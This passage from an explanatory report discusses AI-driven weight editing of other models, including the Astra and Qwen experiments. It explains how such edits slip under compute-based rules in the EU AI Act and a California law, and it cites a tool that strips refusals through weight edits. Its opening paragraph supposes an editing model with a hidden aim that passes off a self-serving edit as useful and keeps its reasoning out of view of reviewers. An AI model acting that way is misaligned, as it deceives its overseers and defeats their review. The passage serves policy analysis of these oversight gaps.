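But a readable change can still have effects that are hard to predict. The instruction "add 0.5 to this bias in 48 layers", which gave the 27B model its largest gain, is easy to understand, but a reader can't tell from it whether the model will also become more willing to give dangerous advice. The problem would be more serious if the editing model had a hidden aim. It could present a useful edit that also served that aim, and a reviewer might not find the reasons for the edit in what the model wrote, since models can do part of their reasoning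 without writing it down. There is no evidence that Astra or the 27B model did this.

### Rules that count training compute

Weight editing could also make rules based on training compute easier to avoid. This is an inference from how the rules work, and none of the experiments examined it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A California law from 2025 uses 10²⁶ operations to define a frontier model. Lawmakers chose these thresholds because compute is easy to measure and used to be a reasonable guide to a model's abilities.

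An edit like Astra's hardly registers on this scale. Running a model takes roughly two operations per weight for each token. If all 50 of Astra's batches had contained 200 answers of the maximum length, the total would have been:

- tokens: 50 × 200 × 32,768 ≈ 3.3 × 10⁸
- operations: 3.3 × 10⁸ × 2 × 8 × 10⁸ ≈ 5 × 10¹⁷

That figure is about 20 million times less than the EU threshold, though it leaves out Astra's own reasoning. The same search on a model with a trillion weights would take about 7 × 10²⁰ operations, still 1/15,000 of the threshold.

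A developer couldn't exempt a large model from the rules by editing it, because the original training would still count. The gap matters more when someone modifies another company's model. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, the modifier generally counts as the provider of a new model only if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. All the edits in these experiments would fall far below that threshold.

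The same gap already exists for ordinary fine-tuning. Syed's project cost about $49, and Heretic removes a model's refusals by editing its weights without a training run. The MIT experiments therefore didn't create the problem. They might make it worse if language models become good enough to give small models dangerous new abilities, but Astra's edit of Qwen brought out only abilities Qwen already had.

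Editing a model's weights can also leave fewer records than training it. A training run usually leaves a dataset, training code and a bill for many hours of computing, while an edit can leave only a short script, which the person who made the edit can delete. If the original model is public, anyone can still compare the two sets of weights and list every difference, as Syed did with Qwen. Only the developer can do this for a closed model.

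*GPT-6徒手“修”好千问小模型，AI开始动别人的脑子了* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese technology news article, raises the question of who has the right to define and modify other people's models. Qwen3.5-0.8B's licence permits anyone to modify it. Users may find it harder to tell who is responsible for an edited model, since it can keep nearly all of the original's weights and still behave quite differently.

Training compute was already becoming a poorer guide to what a model can do. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that were more capable than any before them. A rule that applied only above that figure would not cover them, with or without weight editing.

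*DW11's Shortform* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and several of Anthropic's cofounders, have asked the US government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development. Measures that only count large training runs could miss improvements made by editing a model's weights. Testing a model's abilities after every substantial change would catch those improvements however the developer made them, and would fit Fan and colleagues' request for a safety evaluation of each self-made model. But the best sessions in their experiments took only a few hours each, so a company that ran hundreds at once could produce new versions much faster than people could review them.
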